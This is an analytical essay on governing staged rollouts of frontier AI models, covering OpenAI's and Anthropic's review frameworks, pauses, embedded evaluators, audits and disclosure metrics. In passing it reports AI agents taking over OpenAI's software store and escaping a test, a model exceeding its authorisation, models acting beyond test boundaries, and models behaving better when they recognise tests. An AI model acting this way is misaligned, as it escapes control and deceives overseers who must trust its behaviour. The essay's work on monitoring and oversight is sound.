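OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing the model in isolated environments. When staff begin to use the model in their work, the company tests the model's alignment (whether it acts as people intend) and monitors it closely. At external release, the company adds protection against misuse by customers.

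A model needs a safety review to advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, may review the decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them. A published decision would therefore be much more useful if it stated whether the group reviewed the model, what the group recommended, and whether leadership agreed.

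The move from research to internal use may be the most important of these steps. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cut its frontier training environments off from the live internet and put several layers of isolation around them. Once a model is deployed internally, however, employees can give it access to much of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. The model still has few users, but it can reach far more systems, and OpenAI depends more on alignment and on live monitoring for signs that the model is evading restrictions or leaking data.

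OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch. But a faster switch wouldn't have helped on 27 June, because the on-call staff advised against stopping the run.

OpenAI's training guidelines also propose a more direct way to address the problem, in which a high-priority alert would notify the person on call and automatically pause the run. False alarms would interrupt expensive training. A developer could measure this disruption by counting unnecessary automatic pauses, and staff could restart a harmless run after a short check.

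OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, sets out guidelines for frontier runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run. It treats full safety cases as a goal for the future. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular setting. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment.

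Extending safety cases to deployment would help, since a safety case has to connect the evidence to the decision. But engineers developed them for mature technical systems, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. An outside reviewer should therefore try to refute a safety case, looking in particular for failures that its writers didn't consider.

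OpenAI has stopped work when its safeguards fell behind. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, staff strengthened their research environments, tested them with attacks, and began monitoring more of them. After a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

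Both pauses resemble a hold in the sample table. But for the August pause, OpenAI lists only completed tasks, which are measures of performance. Test results from before and after the work, such as the share of planted incidents that the monitors caught, would show whether it made a difference.

Some of OpenAI's reviews continue after release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. According to a secondary account, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. A six-month interval is too long for reviews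 between stages that are weeks apart, though it suits a model that has been on the market for a year.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and introduced Risk Reports. Anthropic had earlier promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

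Under version 3.0, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has publicly deployed at that time, plus any internal model that it determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Internal models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research are always included.

If Anthropic publicly deploys a model between reports that it considers significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model is risky enough to fall within the reports' scope.

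Both triggers concern the model's abilities and risks, not the number of people who can use it. When Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in June, wider access to the same model would not have set off either trigger under the February wording. The next regular report might have come shortly before the expansion or months after it. An evaluator of a staged rollout would want a third trigger, such as a review whenever the number of organisations doubles.

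The policy also includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and will report on whether it meets them, but that they aren't hard commitments. The goals can be used to track the company's progress but not as exit criteria, because missing one doesn't oblige Anthropic to change who has access.

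### Whether the Mythos discussion was late

Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview's risks on 7 April, when it announced the model. The online post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that one of the two triggers for publication, and possibly both, had required it sooner.

The critic's stronger argument is about what counts as public deployment. Anthropic's own documents treat the limited release announced on 7 April as enough to require a discussion, but many of the launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The critic sees no principled reason why giving access to 40 more organisations should count as public deployment when giving it to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft did not. Anthropic could reply that the earlier access was a small research programme. That reply isn't absurd, because the policy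 doesn't define public deployment, but it makes the rule depend on a distinction that nobody outside the company can check.

The argument about internal deployment is weaker. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect, and published the discussion 42 days later. But the 30-day limit starts only when Anthropic determines that the model is within scope. If it decided this after about 8 March, or never did, it did not miss the deadline.

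Whether the model was within scope depends on how one reads the phrase "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Anthropic's verdict of a very low but higher risk could put the model in scope if "significant" describes the size of the increase, or out of scope if it describes the total risk. The critic considers this part unclear and thinks the whole dispute matters little for the largest risks, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist.

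The first ambiguity matters a good deal for staged rollouts because a release to trusted partners falls between internal and public use. The critic proposes counting any deployment outside Anthropic as public and requiring the company to decide whether a model is within scope before deploying it internally. Both changes would be easy to make, and the second would also prevent a slow decision from delaying the deadline, the way slow detection delays the deadlines for reporting incidents.

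The policy has changed several times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, five days before the announcement, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Anyone judging a decision has to check which version applied when it was made. A criterion that can change during a stage gives outsiders less assurance than a fixed one, though frequent revision is reasonable for a new kind of policy and Anthropic includes a changelog.

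Vague wording may also have legal consequences. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

### How precise company frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of practice. But a company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 51%, so most of them could improve without developing new practices.

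Companies' safety policies commonly include timelines for when and how often to evaluate models, including before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But a schedule doesn't determine what happens after a bad result. Stelling and colleagues found a median score of 21% for risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring against preset thresholds. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept.

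The wording of the frameworks explains much of this. For important steps such as pausing development, most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it isn't clear who makes the final decision or can veto it. A company with such a framework could test its model every month and still release it whatever the results. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may act more or less carefully than its framework requires. The scores also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

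On 1 December 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and that each company show it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit. For the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. This is close to an exit criterion, with the advantage that a cautious company wouldn't lose ground to a careless one. The proposal leaves open who would enforce it.

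OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Evaluators might use perplexity to help decide when a review is due, but they can't use it to establish whether a safeguard works.

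Executive Order 14409, on voluntary early access for the US government, sets a 30-day access period instead of a threshold. That allows a good deal of controlled testing but is short for detecting incidents in use. If incidents took nine days to detect, as in the Hugging Face case, a developer would know of about 70% of the incidents from a 30-day stage by its end. If they took 54 days, as in the Medicare case, it would know of none. A fixed period also ends on schedule whatever the testers have found, so somebody still has to decide which findings would delay the release.

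### Three decisions in 2026

**Claude Fable 5.** In May Anthropic said publicly that the general release of a model like Mythos would have to wait for stronger safeguards. It released Fable 5 the following month. Before the release, it had also made public its April plan to try new safeguards first on a less risky Opus model, and had warned that its existing standard of rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable models. Outsiders therefore knew what to ask about, but "stronger" has no threshold, so even an improvement from stopping 50% of attacks to stopping 60% would count.

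Some of the most useful public evidence came from two events after the launch: Anthropic's reversal of the unannounced switch to a weaker model, and the reported bypass that led to the model's suspension. Both show why the May condition needed a number, though neither proves that the release was a mistake. If Anthropic had published the share of listed attack tasks that testers could complete in May and the share it would accept, anyone could have compared them with the result for Fable 5.

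Before the partner preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June, OpenAI's framework already required the company to minimise the risks sufficiently. OpenAI had said what the preview was for, but not what result would end or extend it. General release began 13 days after the preview started.

A preview with about 20 vetted customers could reveal little about misuse. OpenAI's stated purpose was to test the safeguards, so the most relevant evidence would be the refusal rate in the preview and the results of outside testers who tried to defeat the safeguards.

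Evidence about the internal stage became public only after the release. It included the failures of the long-running model and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's software store, which staff had discovered during the preview. Under the sample table, a suspected incident like the takeover would have led to a hold until investigators understood it. OpenAI might reasonably have argued that the partner preview could continue, but if it had had to publish its decision, it would have had to make that argument before 9 July, when it could still have affected the release.

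In September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to a model already on sale, because the new model didn't stay within its authorisation as well as the company wanted. This is the clearest of the three cases in which a behaviour test changed a decision. The decision probably hurt OpenAI commercially, since a competitor could have used the delay to gain customers.

The public standard beforehand was again that safeguards must sufficiently minimise risk, which sets no limit on how often a model may exceed its permissions. If the limit was 1% of test sessions, for example, and GPT-6.1 exceeded its permissions in 2%, the decision to withhold it would follow from the rule. If there was no limit, the decision depended on the judgement of whoever was in charge at the time, and other leaders might have released it.

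OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, and the next day published its account of how it manages risk between stages. Given the reason for withholding GPT-6.1, the obvious comparison is how often each version exceeded its authorisation in the same tests. A lower rate for GPT-6.2 would show the model had improved. If the rates were similar, OpenAI would have to explain why it accepted a risk it had rejected two months earlier.

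## Independent checks on what developers report

Even if OpenAI published how often GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 exceeded their authorisation, readers would have to trust that it had run the same tests on both models and counted failures the same way. Outsiders can check such figures at four levels: they can re-analyse what the developer has published, test the model themselves, examine internal records with the developer's permission, or use legal authority to demand the records and publish what they find.

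### Four levels of independence

Suppose a developer reports three incidents in 100,000 uses of a model during a preview. Its staff logged twelve but reclassified nine as "near misses", and its monitors did not detect another twelve.

An analyst who has only the published figures can calculate the rate and compare it with earlier reports. If last month's report gave five incidents for the same period and this one gives three, she can ask what happened to the other two. She can't find out about the nine near misses unless the developer has disclosed them. An outside tester can try to cause the same kind of incident, which would show whether the safeguards are weak but not how often anyone has got past them.

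An investigator with access to internal records can read all twelve logged incidents and judge whether the nine should count toward the total, but the developer may still choose which records she sees and what she can publish. An authority with legal powers can demand the records of the nine and publish its conclusion even if the developer objects.

Incident reports cover only the incidents that someone reported. To find or estimate the rest, an investigator has to search the raw logs again, or plant incidents and see how many the monitors catch. Both require access to the monitoring system as well as the reports.

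| Level | Faults it can correct | Faults it usually leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis of published figures | Arithmetic errors, misleading denominators, totals that disagree, unexplained revisions | Anything the developer left out |
| Outside testing of a model | Exaggerated claims about abilities or safeguards | Miscounted uses and incidents; failures during training or internal use |
| Access to internal records | Selective reporting, loose definitions, unpublished failures | Records the developer withholds; findings it redacts |
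| Authority to demand records and publish findings | Refusal to share records; suppression of findings | Incidents that nobody recorded |

The levels are ordered by how much an outsider can establish without taking the developer's word, which is separate from how free the outsider is from the developer's influence. VulnCheck needed no permission to recount Anthropic's ledger and had no access to lose by criticising Anthropic. A tester usually needs the developer's permission and could lose access by criticising the developer. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, which most outsiders never see. But METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

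Testing a finished model also comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, which a tester can't check with access only to the model.

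### Four proposals

In April, a week after the Glasswing launch, Bruce Schneier called for independent audits, mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance metrics, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers (*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, Schneier on Security). He did so because Anthropic had reported that contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time in a sample of 198, but not how often the model flagged sound code. That rate matters because researchers had found that similar models detected nearly every real bug but also reported plausible flaws in code that was already fixed.

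Anthropic met part of the request in May, when it published a true-positive rate for its open-source findings. There is still no such rate for the partners' findings, which is a good argument for making disclosure mandatory. Schneier wants wider access for researchers because 50 companies can't supply all the expertise needed for medical devices, industrial control systems and other specialised software.

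The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concerns Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary 30-day access period for the US government. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models, while cleared government agencies keep the final decision. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

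The same article recommends that the standards agency NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organisation performs. The executive order has none, so nobody can properly judge whether an organisation qualifies. Published criteria would improve staged rollouts because an evaluator could check the admitted organisations against them. The assessors are a less complete solution because, although independent of developers, they would depend on the Department of Defense. If their results stayed classified, the public would have to trust the government instead of the company.

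The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks or protect companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A rule for frontier models could fail in the same way if it covered only models on general sale, because it might never apply to Mythos Preview.

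Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone does not give evaluators evidence. An evaluator working at OpenAI needs a question, the relevant records and time to read them before she can learn anything about a rollout. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which assessors then try to verify or falsify, with public results. Such claims could supply the evaluator's question, and exit criteria would work well as claims. For example, an assessor could check the claim "Our monitors caught 57 of 60 planted incidents" by planting 60 more.

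### Promises and signed agreements

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed on 12 September 2026 to having embedded evaluators at his company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged staff, to speak with employees one-on-one, and to publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process. They also want protection from retaliation and several evaluators with different expertise at each company. They say no evaluator should have other significant business with the company or accept payment that depends on its findings.

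Anthropic's first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, doesn't meet the condition on other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, although each company plans to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years.

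Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to an independent check. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems by 15 October. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table gives the main terms for each evaluator that has published or reported them, except Accenture.

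| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Limits on access or publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff; it must formally confirm what they say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
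| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; a further test of monitoring agreed in outline | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

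Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics argue that these terms fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied in a statement to the US broadcaster NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

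The approved list matters more because in October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less.

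In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of organisations but thinks the company is backing away from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed that voluntary accord on 29 September. The signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which leaves each company to choose its evaluator and decide what the evaluator sees.

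OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they could produce good evidence about the internal stage of a rollout, where the Hugging Face attack began. No subject in the table covers what Glasswing's partners found, fixed or misused.

### Completed assessments

METR finished one large review of Anthropic's internal records before its embedded work produced anything public. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, its researchers studied unpublished data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

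METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR could not have established this from the public report alone.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know that the risk report understated the acceleration but can't check by how much. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

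One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research completed a pilot review at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and found several vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

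The two reviews show that people with access to a developer's records can find faults that its public account omits. In both cases, the developer still controlled much of the evidence. Neither review assessed whether a rollout had met the conditions for widening access, and the developers hadn't published those conditions in a testable form.

### Legal powers in Illinois and the EU

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that only a legal mandate would correct the imbalance between evaluators and companies. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* overlooks when it says that no law requires outside evaluation.

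An annual audit could check a developer's records of a stage afterwards, but it would come too late to influence most decisions to widen access, since a stage can be as short as the 13-day GPT-5.6 preview. Its value will also depend on its scope, as the New York hiring law showed. Auditors who examine only whether a company complied with its own framework will learn little if the framework has no thresholds.

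The EU already has stronger powers. Its AI Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators, but it lets the European Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. If those aren't enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through its API or to the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or supplying misleading information.

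The Commission could use its powers to obtain records that no voluntary agreement covers. It may not make its findings public, because officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission also chooses when to use these powers, and, like the EU Code, they may not cover unreleased research models.

### Objections and replies

Developers' strongest objection concerns confidentiality. They fear that published findings will leak trade secrets and that evaluators will take what they learn to rivals. This concern had some basis in METR's review of Anthropic, because an explanation of why development was speeding up could also help competitors speed up their own. Figures about a rollout rarely carry this risk. Knowing how many organisations were in a preview or when an incident happened doesn't help anyone build a better model. Where a redaction is necessary, the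 evaluator should at least be able to say how it affects the conclusions, as Apollo's terms with OpenAI allow.

Security is a more serious concern because some findings, such as a working bypass or a list of unpatched flaws, are dangerous in themselves. Outside testing can also cause incidents. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two testing partners had found cases of models acting outside a test's intended boundaries. Some such tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its full ability.

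Evaluators can reduce these risks by working in secure facilities and delaying publication of technical details until there is a fix. METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices during their pilot and never took them off the premises. Keeping the work in-house does not guarantee safety either, as OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that its own staff were running.

**Checks take time and money.** The Federation of American Scientists concedes this but considers the cost manageable because its proposed assessors already have secure facilities, technical staff and government contracts. Finding enough time is harder. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days for Astra, and SecureBio got four.

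Twenty business days is about four weeks, more than twice the length of the GPT-5.6 preview. But it would fit within a 90-day stage, and an evaluator can work while the stage is running. This matters most for a rollout like Glasswing, where defenders could keep using the model during the check. A developer would need the result only before admitting more users.

The objection that evaluators depend on developers has the weakest reply. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free computing and access to unreleased models, and METR acknowledges that this encourages it to stay on good terms with them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) documents how donors and former AI company staff connect many of the evaluation groups to the industry. For example, Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, is led by someone who used to advise OpenAI on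 policy and ethics.

Disclosure rules catch only some of these ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the employment check in AEF-1 misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating a salary with the company she is assessing. AEF-1 also cannot remove the fear that an organisation will not be invited back if it writes a critical report.

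In reply, the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield points out that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so a ban on every connection might leave nobody qualified. METR also depended on Anthropic for access and still published criticism of its risk report. That is only one case, though, and the public can't see what other evaluators decided to leave out.

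Evaluators' financial dependence on developers is easier to fix than their dependence on developers for access. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic itself says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. If all developers paid into a fund and a separate body assigned evaluators for fixed terms, no developer could punish an evaluator for an unfavorable report by cancelling its contract. Access would still need to be guaranteed by law or by a contract that the developer can't end early.

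The last objection is that evaluation science is too weak to support firm conclusions. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) finds that common benchmarks have validity problems and that case-by-case testing rarely scales. Apollo Research (2026) warns that models can also recognise tests and behave better during them. A more independent tester may therefore get the same misleading result. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) add that the companies selling AI help design the evaluations that governments might use to regulate them.

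These are good reasons to doubt a claim that a model is safe. They apply much less to an audit of what happened during a stage, because establishing how many people used the model, or when staff first noticed an incident, depends more on record-keeping than on a new science of model behaviour.

Mandatory figures would also give developers a reason to game them. Gasser (2026) argues in *AI's Measurement Trap* that AI makes this old problem especially hard to avoid. If governments judged rollouts by the number of incidents, for example, a developer could narrow its definition of an incident. The remedy is for the developer to publish its definition and have an outsider reclassify a sample of the events that staff decided not to count.

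### A minimum data release

A developer could publish the following data for every stage without revealing how its model works. The example is an illustrative 90-day preview.

| Item | What to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Number and type of users, and how unevenly they used the model | 200 organisations, of which ten accounted for 60% of uses |
| Uses | Total number, with the unit | 100,000 agent sessions |
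| Definitions | What counts as an incident, a near miss and a fix, with the date of any change | Incident: the model reads or changes data without permission |
| Denominators | The total behind each percentage, including cases that nobody reviewed | Monitors flagged 2,000 sessions; staff reviewed a random 1,500 |
| Detection coverage | Share of planted incidents that monitors flagged, by type | 48 of 60 |
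| Incidents | Dates when each one occurred, when staff recognised and contained it, and when they told victims | Four confirmed, with four dates for each |
| Changes to earlier figures | Old value, new value and reason | Incidents by day 60 corrected from one to two after staff reclassified a near miss |

With these entries, a reader can adjust the raw rate of four incidents per 100,000 to account for missed incidents. Staff found the four by reviewing three quarters of the flagged sessions, so reviewing the rest would probably bring the total to about 5.3. The monitors flagged 80% of planted incidents, which suggests that the true number is closer to 5.3 ÷ 0.8, or about seven. This estimate is rough because there are so few incidents, and it assumes that real incidents are as easy to detect as planted ones.

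The developer should publish the data with each decision about access and update them after one detection delay. It can delay publishing details of an unpatched flaw or a working bypass, but it should include the incident in the total immediately.

A head-start rollout also needs counts of the flaws that partners found, confirmed, reported and fixed, along with the share of machines that have each fix. For Glasswing's open-source work, Anthropic already publishes most of these counts. For partners' own software, combined totals would be enough, so no partner would have to reveal its own results.
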